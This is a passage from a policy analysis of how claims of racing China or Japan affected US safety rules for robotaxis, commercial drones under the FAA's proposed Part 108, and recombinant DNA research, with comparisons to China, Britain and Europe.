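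In February 2025 the cost-cutting drive led by Musk removed about 4% of NHTSA's staff, including nearly half of a small team of vehicle automation specialists. Critics pointed out that the agency regulates Tesla. One dismissed official argued that the cuts would slow deployment, because companies need agency staff who understand the technology well enough to process exemptions and write new rules.

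Exemption decisions do not seem to have slowed since the staff cuts. NHTSA decided on Zoox's application in about ten months, whereas Nuro had waited about sixteen. General Motors applied in January 2018 for an exemption for a car without a steering wheel. NHTSA took fourteen months to ask for public comments, and the company later withdrew the application. These delays occurred before the staff cuts, so they had other causes. NHTSA now considers its old procedure inadequate because the agency tried to write permanent conditions for technology that was still changing.

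The official's prediction may still hold for standards, which take more expertise than exemptions. Ten years after the first federal policy, NHTSA is still asking how to test an automated driver. Under pressure to act, an agency with few specialists can grant exemptions to individual companies much sooner than it can write a general standard. Limited capacity would explain why the changes came as exemptions rather than standards better than it would explain whether they loosened or tightened the rules.

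### What the crash record supports

Evidence that automated vehicles are safer than regulators feared could justify easing some rules. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo was involved in both studies, but it does not control insurance claims.

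Deaths are too rare for a meaningful comparison over 56.7 million miles. Americans suffer about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, which amounts to about 0.7 deaths over that distance. If the death rate per mile is *r*, the chance of no deaths in *m* miles is roughly e^(−*rm*). A company with no deaths can show with 95% confidence that it is safer than average once this chance, calculated at the human death rate, falls to 5%. That takes about 3/*r*, or 240 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, used the same reasoning and arrived at 275 million miles with the lower death rate of the time.

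Waymo's safety record is good evidence about its own vehicles in the cities where it has chosen to operate, but it is little evidence about Zoox's or Tesla's vehicles, which have different software and sensors. NHTSA's crash reports cannot be used to calculate those companies' crash rates, because companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drove. Waymo also achieved its record in cars with ordinary controls, which federal law already allowed. The record is a reason to let good automated drivers onto the road, but not to drop particular equipment rules or cut crash reporting.

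Other evidence supports stricter rules. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some had driven through construction zones at speed, and its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. On 8 July NHTSA warned developers in a letter that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services. Some had blocked ambulances or driven into emergency scenes. The letter set no binding requirement, but a bill introduced soon afterwards would require companies to run an emergency hotline with a 30-second response time and to keep their vehicles out of a closed area within two minutes of a notice.

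Duffy himself has given different reasons for the policy. When he announced a national strategy in September 2026, he justified the policy on the grounds that it would reduce road deaths and improve mobility (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). According to Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026), the strategy creates no binding obligations and leaves the division of powers between Washington and the states unchanged. If the policy stays much the same while the reasons given for it change, the China argument is probably not essential to it.

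Race rhetoric may still have affected how quickly regulators acted and what they prioritized. Transport Secretary Duffy has publicly promised to beat China, which gives him a reason to want robotaxi applications handled quickly, and NHTSA opened the demonstration exemptions on the day of his speech. The public documents don't show whether NHTSA had already planned that change or how long it would otherwise have taken, though internal records might.

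### China and Britain

In China, a car model must meet mandatory standards to get government approval before it can go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 with its driver-assistance system on approached roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province at 116 km/h. The system warned the driver, who took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier seconds later and three students died. Within three weeks China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems can do and to stop testing unfinished software on customers.

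The ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that September, and the final standard takes effect in January 2027. The system must detect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes on the road, and give stronger warnings if the driver stays inattentive. Manufacturers must also test the system on tracks and roads and record data that investigators can use after a crash.

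A second mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 and takes effect in July 2027. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reported new rules in August. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and support their safety claims with a documented case and tests. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive human. If it reaches its limits, it must safely hand over control or come to a safe stop. Huang's *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (2026) compares the plan with American proposals to drop requirements for manual controls.

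The United States had evidence of a similar hazard. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reported on two fatal crashes in which drivers had relied too heavily on Level 2 systems. It recommended that NHTSA regulate such systems, but NHTSA had not responded by the time Covington reviewed the first half of the year. The United States lacks such a rule even though, according to Brooks, Level 2 vehicles have been involved in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than vehicles at all the higher levels combined.

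Similar accidents led to a binding standard in China but so far only a recommendation in the United States, so new evidence can't fully explain the difference. A Chinese ministry that approves every model can impose requirements more easily than NHTSA, which has to propose a rule, answer comments and possibly defend the result in court. The Chinese government also had a commercial reason to act, since further deaths could have turned buyers against a technology it wanted to promote.

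China was promoting the technology throughout. Days before the Level 2 draft appeared, the government published a plan for the car industry that called for conditional approval of Level 3 vehicles. In December 2025 it approved two Level 3 models, one for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h and the other for certain roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. The new standard for Levels 3 and 4 should also help the industry by giving manufacturers a clearer route from local trials to national approval.

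China's example weakens the assumption that a country needs looser safety rules to lead. By the Chamber of Commerce's own account, China is ahead on several measures, and it requires approval before sale. Strict rules may still have slowed Chinese companies, but subsidies, cheap manufacturing and support from city governments may have more than made up for the delay. Outsiders also can't easily tell how strictly China enforces its rules, because it has no public crash database comparable to NHTSA's.

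On 24 June 2026 the United States and China both voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. It requires a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after vehicles go into service. It will not bind companies in the United States unless NHTSA writes it into American rules, but the agency has welcomed the prospect of manufacturers developing one system for many markets. That prospect gives exporters in both countries a reason to support common requirements, which is the commercial logic behind Vogel's California effect.

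Britain put its general safety requirement into law before allowing self-driving cars on the market. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is not liable for driving offences while the system is in control. Inspectors can investigate incidents, and misleading marketing is an offence. The government plans to implement the full system in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, citing jobs and investment, it brought forward small commercial pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026, but it did not lower the Act's safety requirement to allow them.

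## Commercial drones in the United States

In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, to publish a final rule on long-distance drone flights within 240 days. That deadline allows a test of timing that the vehicle rules do not. The president, the transport secretary and much of the industry all wanted the rule quickly, so if race rhetoric can hurry a rule through an agency, it had a good chance of doing so here.

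### Why operators have to see their drones

Pilots of small aircraft avoid each other largely by looking out of the window. A drone has no pilot on board, so the FAA requires the operator on the ground to keep watch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains the requirement in *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Operators must keep the drone in view so that they know its position and heading. They must also watch for other aircraft and give way to all of them. Helicopters, gliders and crop dusters often fly below 500 feet, in the same airspace as small drones.

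When a drone flies out of its operator's sight, the operator needs another way to avoid collisions. Most operators rely on ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), a system in which aircraft broadcast their GPS position at least once a second. A drone operator with a receiver can detect these aircraft from a few miles away. But the FAA requires transmitters only in certain airspace, mainly around large airports and at high altitudes, and some gliders and balloons have no electrical system to power them.

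Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect aircraft that do not broadcast. But according to the companies and researchers GAO interviewed, cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and radar is hard to move.

### Exemptions, Part 107 and remote identification

In 2012 Congress first told the FAA to integrate drones into the national airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The law set a target of September 2015 and let the agency approve individual operators in the meantime. The FAA granted the first exemptions of this kind to film and television companies in September 2014, and thousands more over the next two years.

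Amazon used a version of the race argument in this period. It complained that the FAA was so slow to approve outdoor tests of delivery drones that the company had to test them abroad. In March 2015 Paul Misener, an Amazon vice president, told a Senate subcommittee that by the time the FAA approved a prototype, the company had already replaced it. Within weeks, the FAA cleared Amazon to test newer drones. The complaint may have helped, but Amazon really was testing in other countries, so officials may have been responding to the competition itself.

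Amazon's permission covered only its own tests. In 2016 the FAA issued its general rule for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, and kept the sight requirement. Companies no longer needed an exemption for ordinary flights with drones under 55 pounds, which made flying much easier. To fly out of sight, they had to apply for a waiver and show how the drone would avoid other aircraft.

Delivery companies faced a harder approval process. A company that uses drones to carry other people's goods beyond the operator's sight needs the kind of air carrier certificate that the FAA designed for charter airlines and air taxis. Only seven drone operators have obtained one since 2019, according to *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors who hope to profit from deregulation.

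In January 2021 the FAA added a requirement called remote identification. Most drones must now broadcast their identity and position by radio, which helps police find the operator. The agency published this requirement alongside a rule allowing routine flights at night and over people, tightening one part of drone regulation while loosening another. Remote identification does little to prevent collisions with crewed aircraft. FAA officials told GAO that they had not designed it for that, and one study found that some compliant drones' signals reach only a fraction as far as others'.

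### Who has to give way

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, rules for routine drone flights out of the operator's sight. An approved company could fly many routes without asking for permission each time. DroneXL, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds and limits flights to 400 feet above the ground. Companies would also have new duties, such as training their own flight staff and appointing a supervisor responsible for safety.

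The most disputed clause would give these drones "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft", as the agency put it in FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). A crewed aircraft would keep priority in four situations:

- It broadcasts its position through ADS-B or an approved alternative.
- It is in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports.
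- It is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- It is flying over one of the most densely populated areas.

If a delivery drone approaches a crop duster that is spraying a remote field without a transmitter, the drone must currently give way, but the proposal would require the crop duster's pilot to give way instead.

The FAA received about 3,100 comments on Part 108, and more than half discussed this change. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents 300,000 people, was among the main objectors. AOPA (2025) argued that pilots cannot give way to something they cannot see. It cited a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which estimated that pilots near airports had far less than a 50% chance of spotting a small drone, and well under a 10% chance for drones like those hobbyists fly. Existing rules also give priority to the less manoeuvrable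 aircraft, and many drones can stop and hover.

The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop dusters, wrote in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". General Aviation News (2025) reported that the Experimental Aircraft Association also examined the clause closely.

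These pilots are incumbents in the sense used here because they benefit from the existing priority rule. Some do not want to pay for a transmitter or let the authorities track them. AOPA also complained that drone companies pay nothing into the trust fund that helps finance aviation, and argued that newcomers should bear the cost of avoiding collisions. But its point about visibility is sound regardless of its members' interests.

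CSIS, a think tank that supports Part 108, makes a related criticism. *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that the number of people on the ground affects how much harm a falling drone could do, but is a poor guide to whether a drone will hit another aircraft. A drone over empty farmland may be more likely than one over a city to meet a crop duster. CSIS wants drones to be able to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position wherever there is a meaningful risk of meeting one.

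The FAA proposed such a requirement only for Class B and C airspace and the most densely populated areas. Some commenters objected even to this, saying the technology was too expensive and had not been shown to improve safety. One drone company told GAO that extra sensors also add weight, which makes a collision more dangerous. Many commenters wanted crewed aircraft at low altitude to carry transmitters instead. The FAA had considered requiring this below 500 feet, but was concerned about the cost to pilots.

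The change may be smaller in practice than it appears. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, and most relied on ADS-B to detect other aircraft. Many drones may therefore already be unable to detect an aircraft that is not broadcasting its position. Part 108 would still loosen the rules, because the FAA would no longer check each operation in advance and the duty to avoid a collision would shift to the other aircraft's pilot, who may not see the drone.

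The idea is older than Trump's order. In June 2021 the FAA set up an advisory committee whose members included Amazon and Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent. In March 2022 the committee recommended that crewed aircraft without transmitters give way to drones. AOPA, also a member, formally dissented. According to AOPA, everyone in the committee's industry leadership came from the drone sector.

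FAA officials told GAO that the committee's recommendation did not account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and military aircraft that may turn it off. The agency still proposed a version with exceptions. Drone companies had sought the change three years earlier and stood to save money on sensors, so their influence explains this clause better than the 2025 rhetoric does.

### The work the FAA put off

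The dispute would be easier to settle if every pilot could buy a cheap portable transmitter. The FAA has written performance standards for a simple beacon, but GAO found that nobody had manufactured one, partly because of the development cost. Government and industry have tested portable prototypes. In January 2026 the agency was still asking the public which suitable devices existed and how soon others could go on sale. A pilot without ADS-B could therefore lose priority before the cheaper alternative is available.

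The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, with the first parts of the system working by about 2035. ADS-B cannot do this alone, because large numbers of drones could overload its radio frequencies. GAO found that the FAA had not decided on specific steps toward a replacement. The FAA's plan for drone detection ran to 2030 but listed no milestones after 2026. Officials said they had limited resources and had focused on Part 108 and waivers. The Department of Transportation accepted GAO's recommendation to set out roles, costs and milestones.

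This is good evidence that the FAA lacked capacity, but not that the shortage delayed Part 108, which was one of the agency's priorities. The shortage affected technical work that might have made the right-of-way clause unnecessary. Pressure for a fast rule may have encouraged this choice, but Congress had also given the FAA a deadline.

Part 108 would also require more supervision. CSIS questions whether the FAA has the capacity to inspect the new operators, and notes that the proposal contains little on maintenance standards. Existing restrictions are hard to enforce. The National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017.

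Meanwhile, waivers seem to have become easier to get. Fox News (2025) reported a total of 657 waivers when the FAA announced its proposal in August 2025, and GAO's figure for December was over 1,000. If both counted the same thing, the total rose by more than half in about four months. Trump's order had directed the FAA to use AI to review waiver applications faster, but it is unclear from these figures whether that caused the increase. As with robotaxis, companies received individual permissions while the general rule was unfinished.

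### Stricter rules for foreign drones

Trump's order also favoured domestic manufacturers. *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (White House, 2025) told agencies to prioritise American-made drones, called for a list of foreign companies that posed supply-chain risks, and directed the commerce secretary to protect the supply chain from foreign control. The order does not name China, but the Chinese company DJI makes most of the drones that Americans fly.

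Congress had already barred the armed forces, and later other federal agencies, from buying Chinese drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and critical components to a list of equipment it will not approve. This kept new foreign models off the American market, but shops could still sell models that were already approved.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 could add another barrier by requiring a drone's country of origin to have an agreement with the United States. Critics call this a backdoor ban on Chinese models. Governments commonly use such agreements to recognise each other's approval of aircraft, so the FAA might have proposed the requirement even without rivalry with China. According to DroneXL, DJI warned that the draft would exclude foreign drones and shut out operators who fly manually.

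The case for these restrictions rests partly on fears of spying and dependence on a hostile supplier, which would exist even if the United States were far ahead. The order combines those fears with a call for American leadership, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Political rivalry seems to have made rules for Chinese products stricter, while politicians also used it to justify making it easier for domestic companies to fly drones. Similarly, in the pilot experiment by Zhang and Zu, people wanted more restrictions on a technology when a competitor owned it.

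American drone makers gain from the restrictions, while police forces, farmers and small businesses lose access to cheap, capable equipment. Because the restrictions keep out new models from the most popular manufacturer, they make more sense as help for domestic industry than as a way simply to get more drones in the air.

Looking at who benefits from each rule also helps to separate sincere reasons from pretexts. Restrictions on DJI, a Chinese firm, help its direct competitors. The right-of-way clause mainly helps operators such as Amazon and Wing, which face little Chinese competition for deliveries to American homes. The need to beat China therefore explains the import restrictions better than the right-of-way clause, which could endanger pilots.

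The government was also preparing a restriction that applied to American drones. In May 2025 Duffy sent the White House drafts of Part 108 and of a rule on flights near certain fixed sites, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2025). The resulting proposal would create a process for limiting such flights (Ryan, *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

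### Europe's risk categories

Since the end of 2020, the European Union has applied common drone rules that divide flights into three categories by risk. Low-risk flights need no permission if the drone weighs under 25 kilograms, stays below 120 metres and remains in sight. Most flights out of sight fall into the middle category, where the operator normally has to assess the risk on the ground and in the air and get approval from a national authority. The riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers, are subject to rules similar to those for crewed aircraft.

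Europe therefore still checks many of the flights that Part 108 would free from individual approval. It also has a different rule for crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Since 2023, countries have been able to designate "U-space" zones for heavy drone traffic, and crewed aircraft that enter one while not under air traffic control must make their position electronically visible. This also imposes a cost on pilots, but only in those zones, and it gives drones the information they need to avoid a collision.

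DroneXL notes that the EU, China and Japan already have broader rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, so the United States is behind them. The EU adopted its system without an American-style order on drone dominance, so a government can allow such flights without one.

### The missed deadline

The proposal and the political campaign for it overlapped, but they did not begin together.

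| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The advisory committee recommends the right-of-way change |
| May 2024 | Congress requires a proposal within four months, and a final rule within 16 months of the proposal |
| Mid-May 2025 | Duffy sends the draft proposal to the White House for review |
| 6 June 2025 | Trump orders a proposal within 30 days and a final rule within 240 days |
| 7 August 2025 | The FAA publishes the proposal |
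| 28 January 2026 | The FAA reopens comments for two weeks |
| 1 February 2026 | Trump's deadline passes |
| 10 July 2026 | The FAA sends the draft final rule to the White House |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House is still reviewing it |
| 7 December 2026 | Deadline set by Congress |

Trump's order cannot have prompted the FAA to propose a rule, since the draft was already under review when he signed the order. Industry groups were also pressing for speed. In a coalition letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) complained that waivers were costly and slow. In Post & Parcel's *U.S. Department of Transportation Advances Key Drone Rules*, the drone industry's trade association appealed to "U.S. global competitiveness", but added that the rules had reached this stage before.

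Race rhetoric was prominent at the launch. Duffy said in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Rule* (2025) that "America – not China – will lead the way". The official summary in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) instead says that the 2024 law directed the agency to write the proposal. As with the Zoox exemption, these statements are only weak evidence of what motivated the officials.

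The order may still have brought the proposal forward. The FAA published the proposal two months after Trump signed, almost eleven months after Congress's deadline of September 2024. But Trump's deadline for the final rule only asked the agency to make up the time it had lost. If the FAA had met Congress's deadline for the proposal, the 16-month limit for the final rule would have expired in mid-January 2026, about two weeks before Trump's date.

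Four days before Trump's deadline, the FAA reopened comments on right of way and on devices that make aircraft visible to drones. If it had cared only about speed, it could have published the clause as drafted. The decision fits Carpenter's account of cautious regulators well, since the FAA would take much of the blame if a delivery drone brought down a crewed aircraft. Trump's order also allowed some delay, because it asked for a final rule within 240 days "as appropriate".

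The pressure for speed was still visible in the FAA's refusal to allow more than the two weeks for comments (AVweb, *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*). However, FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior transport official resisted the industry's demands for haste, wanting to avoid a rushed rule that might favour established companies or lock in one technology.

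The delay since July is harder to attribute to a cautious FAA. OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, cleared the proposal in under three months in 2025, but by 3 December it had held the final version for almost five. On that date, more than ten months after Trump's deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review. Gayed blames bureaucratic friction, but the cause could also be disagreement over collisions, or lobbying by pilots or drone companies.

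Race rhetoric has therefore had a limited effect on flight safety rules so far. It gave the proposal political support and may have hurried its publication, but crewed aircraft still have priority and companies still need waivers to fly drones out of sight. Once the FAA publishes the final rule, researchers can compare it with the July draft, as Haeder and Yackee did with other rules. If the White House restored priority for drones after the FAA had removed it, that would be much stronger evidence of political pressure than Duffy's speech. Researchers would still need internal records to show whether the pressure came from fear of China or from the delivery companies.

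## Genetic engineering rules in the United States, 1974 to 1992

Historians have had decades to study how the United States set and then relaxed its first rules on genetic engineering, whereas most of the internal records behind the recent vehicle and drone decisions are closed. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Susan Wright writes that genetic engineering "may be the best documented technology ever to emerge from a laboratory". But Wright and the officials who ran the system disagree about why the rules were relaxed.

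### The hazards scientists feared

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining genes from different organisms. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the usual method, in which a scientist takes a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, cuts it open with an enzyme, inserts DNA from another species, and puts the loop back into a bacterium. When the bacterium divides, both new cells carry a copy. The added DNA is usually less than a thousandth of the total, but it can be enough to make the bacterium produce a human protein such as insulin.

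The controversy began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. Berg wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and a student in the laboratory wanted to know whether the virus's genes would multiply inside bacteria. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry tumour genes into people. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous germs, and some still transferred cultures by sucking them into a glass tube plugged with cotton.

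In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines. About 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions. NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA first met the day after the conference ended.

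### The 1976 guidelines

NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of physical containment:

- P1 was the standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 required air to flow inwards through the whole laboratory, so that germs would not drift out.
- P4 required airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through built-in gloves.

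The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The basic level, EK1, allowed a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature.

Universities and other institutions that received NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing it, and other federal agencies adopted the same terms. Companies generally did not have to follow them, though most chose to. A few places, including Princeton, Berkeley and Maryland, made the guidelines mandatory by local or state law.

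### The bills that failed

Congress came close to making safety rules binding on everyone. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend the guidelines to private industry. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, would have set up a federal commission to license research facilities, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) described federal legislation as "impending". Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977 alone, but Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, counts 12 for the whole two-year Congress. Full committees approved two major bills, but neither reached the floor of the House or Senate, according to Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982).

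In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson attributes the bills' loss of support mainly to hard lobbying by scientists. One of the scientists behind the 1974 appeal wrote in October 1977 that experience and deeper analysis had changed their view of the risks, and that the proposed law would needlessly slow research. Supporters of legislation also disagreed about whether a federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules.

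Drug companies had less to fear from a law than university scientists did. According to a trade-press article enclosed in a 1977 letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker, the companies thought they could meet federal laws better than other laboratories could. This fits Peltzman's point that regulation can help large firms that have the means to comply.

The bills' failure left industry outside the mandatory system, though it did not loosen any existing rule. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a much weaker bill that would only have required laboratories outside the system to notify the government of their work. Congress took no action on that either.

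### What each relaxation changed

NIH meanwhile relaxed the guidelines in stages.

| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment for experiments in general, exempted those it considered least hazardous, and created a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lowered physical containment for some K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify only a local safety committee instead of NIH |
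| November 1980 | Lowered containment for experiments with other host cells and changed the notification procedures again |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simplified the guidelines, but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required advance review of certain experiments |

The January 1980 change mattered because about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12. The 1981 exemption then removed most of that work from the guidelines altogether.

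Some of the changes strengthened oversight. From December 1978, at least six of the advisory committee's 25 voting members had to come from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Each local safety committee needed at least two members from outside the institution. In 1981 the scientists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee rejected the proposal, and in February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory.

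### New evidence or outside pressure

Fredrickson and Talbot, both NIH officials, attribute the relaxations mainly to better knowledge. Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists who wrote the 1976 guidelines should have consulted more experts on infection. Such experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and, according to Talbot, agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH later paid for experiments to measure the risks, and millions of recombinant organisms caused no known harm.

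Wright argues that the dispute ended because powerful interests prevailed, "not through the resolution of technical problems". These interests included national governments, multinational corporations, new genetic engineering firms and scientists themselves. In Wright's view, the science was too uncertain to determine any particular policy. Wright's book *Molecular Politics* (1994) dates the start of the rules' dismantling to 1979, when Wallace Rowe and Allan Campbell proposed relaxing them further.

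The order of events does not fit a simple version of either account. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months of their release, and the advisory committee began that work in January 1977, five months before the Falmouth meeting. The meeting therefore cannot have started the revision, though it may well have shaped the draft that NIH published in September. NIH did not propose its formal programme for assessing risks until April 1979, after the first major relaxation, so that relaxation must have relied mostly on expert judgement and existing studies.

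Industry was involved early too. Wright's sources include a record of NIH's director meeting companies in June 1976 and a Washington Post report from that November that the drug industry wanted to change the rules. Drug manufacturers met senior health officials in October 1978, while the government was finishing the first revision. Fredrickson acknowledges that NIH met drug firms at this stage, but it also met environmentalists. By Fredrickson's account, the final round of consultation modestly increased procedure and gave the public more seats on the advisory committee. Those changes would be surprising if companies had controlled the outcome.

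The content of the changes is better evidence of their cause than their order is. If new evidence was the main cause, NIH should have relaxed the rules first and furthest for the organism that the evidence was about. It largely did. The 1980 and 1981 changes began with K-12 and then spread to other hosts, for which the evidence was weaker.

Even for K-12, the experts' conclusion may have been narrower than Talbot's summary. Fredrickson wrote that K-12 was unlikely to become an *epidemic* pathogen, meaning one that spreads from person to person. A bacterium that doesn't spread this way might still make a laboratory worker ill. This supports Wright's claim that scientists had not answered every question about safety.

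Pressure from companies better explains the changes to the volume limit. Under the early guidelines, researchers could not grow more than 10 litres of recombinant organisms without special permission. A 1982 article from the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in the sciences, reports that companies objected because they needed larger volumes to develop industrial processes. It adds that they also feared having to disclose trade secrets, and that NIH relaxed the guidelines partly in response. The evidence on K-12 was also relevant, since a harmless strain may be harmless in a large tank too, but companies benefited most from the change.

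The strongest support for the view that evidence mattered comes from the scientists who had earlier advocated caution. In 1974 they had asked for a pause for the sake of safety, even though it held up their own research, so their later change of mind deserves some weight. By early 1979 one of them, Maxine Singer, worried that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly, according to LeRoy Walters's foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001). But they also wanted to get on with their work, and the commercial stakes were growing. By the end of 1981 investors and scientists had founded more than 80 American biotechnology companies.

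NIH's limited capacity affected when the rules were relaxed. The 1976 guidelines contained no procedure for revising them, and NIH had to approve every change to a research project. Legal challenges and a long environmental review added to the work, and Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of the director's time from 1976 to 1978. The rules therefore barely changed for two and a half years, although the need for revision was clear for the last two. The later relaxations came quickly partly because overdue revisions had accumulated.

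### The comparison with Britain

Britain is the most useful test of Wright's account, because regulators there had access to the same science. In 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which, unlike the American committee, included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. Wright finds that British policy differed from American policy until 1978, and attributes the difference to the unions' influence. After that, in Wright's account, pressure to deregulate and concern about international competitiveness overcame the union representatives' reservations, and the two countries' policies became similar again.

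The temporary difference is good evidence that organised groups can affect how quickly a government acts on scientific findings. However, the two systems also differed in design. Fredrickson notes that American scientists wrote a detailed code, while the British started with minimum rules and developed them case by case. British regulators later assessed organisms by how likely they were to survive and do harm. Under that method, producing insulin and interferon required less containment in Britain than in the United States, so British rules were not stricter in every respect.

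It is harder to say why the policies converged. Walters writes that industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their rules roughly in parallel. Competition for the same industry would explain this, but so would reading the same studies. Statistical research on rival governments has the same difficulty, because a shock that affects all of them at once can make them act alike even if they aren't responding to each other.

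If British union representatives gave way because they feared losing an industry, this would be a clear case of race rhetoric weakening the defence of a safety rule. The safety record may also have persuaded them, or they may have wanted the jobs. Minutes explaining why they changed position would help to distinguish these reasons, particularly if they spoke differently in private.

### Fear of Japan

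The loudest US warnings about a foreign rival came after most of the relaxations. Japan's government declared biotechnology a national priority in 1981. The National Academies' *Biotechnology in Japan* reports that Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone spent 15 or 20 minutes at the 1983 economic summit telling President Ronald Reagan about recombinant DNA. It also quotes a warning that America could lose its "fragile, competitive lead". In 1985 Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official, told an industry conference that the United States led the world but that Japan was the main competitor. SUNS (1985), a trade and development news service, reported his figure that Japan had obtained 60% of 2,400 biotechnology patents granted between 1977 and 1981.

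These warnings cannot have caused the relaxations of 1978 to 1982. Officials may have worried about foreign competitors earlier, as Wright argues, but the case that race rhetoric was a main cause in the United States is weaker than the case for new evidence or industry pressure.

The United States feared competition from Japan even though Japan had stricter rules for genetic engineering. In a 1984 study for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment expected Japan to be the leading competitor because of its experience with industrial fermentation and its government's support. But of the six countries compared in the chapter *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, Japan had the strictest guidelines for recombinant DNA and the United States had the loosest (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984). A Japanese company needed government permission to work with more than 20 litres, and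 only six had obtained it. Japan was expected to relax this limit soon, perhaps because it too was worried about falling behind.

The study rated regulation as only moderately important for competitiveness, behind finance, research funding and trained staff. It left out the benefits of regulation because the office lacked the data to compare the costs of rules with the harm they prevented. Competitiveness studies of this kind will tend to make safety rules look like nothing but an expense.

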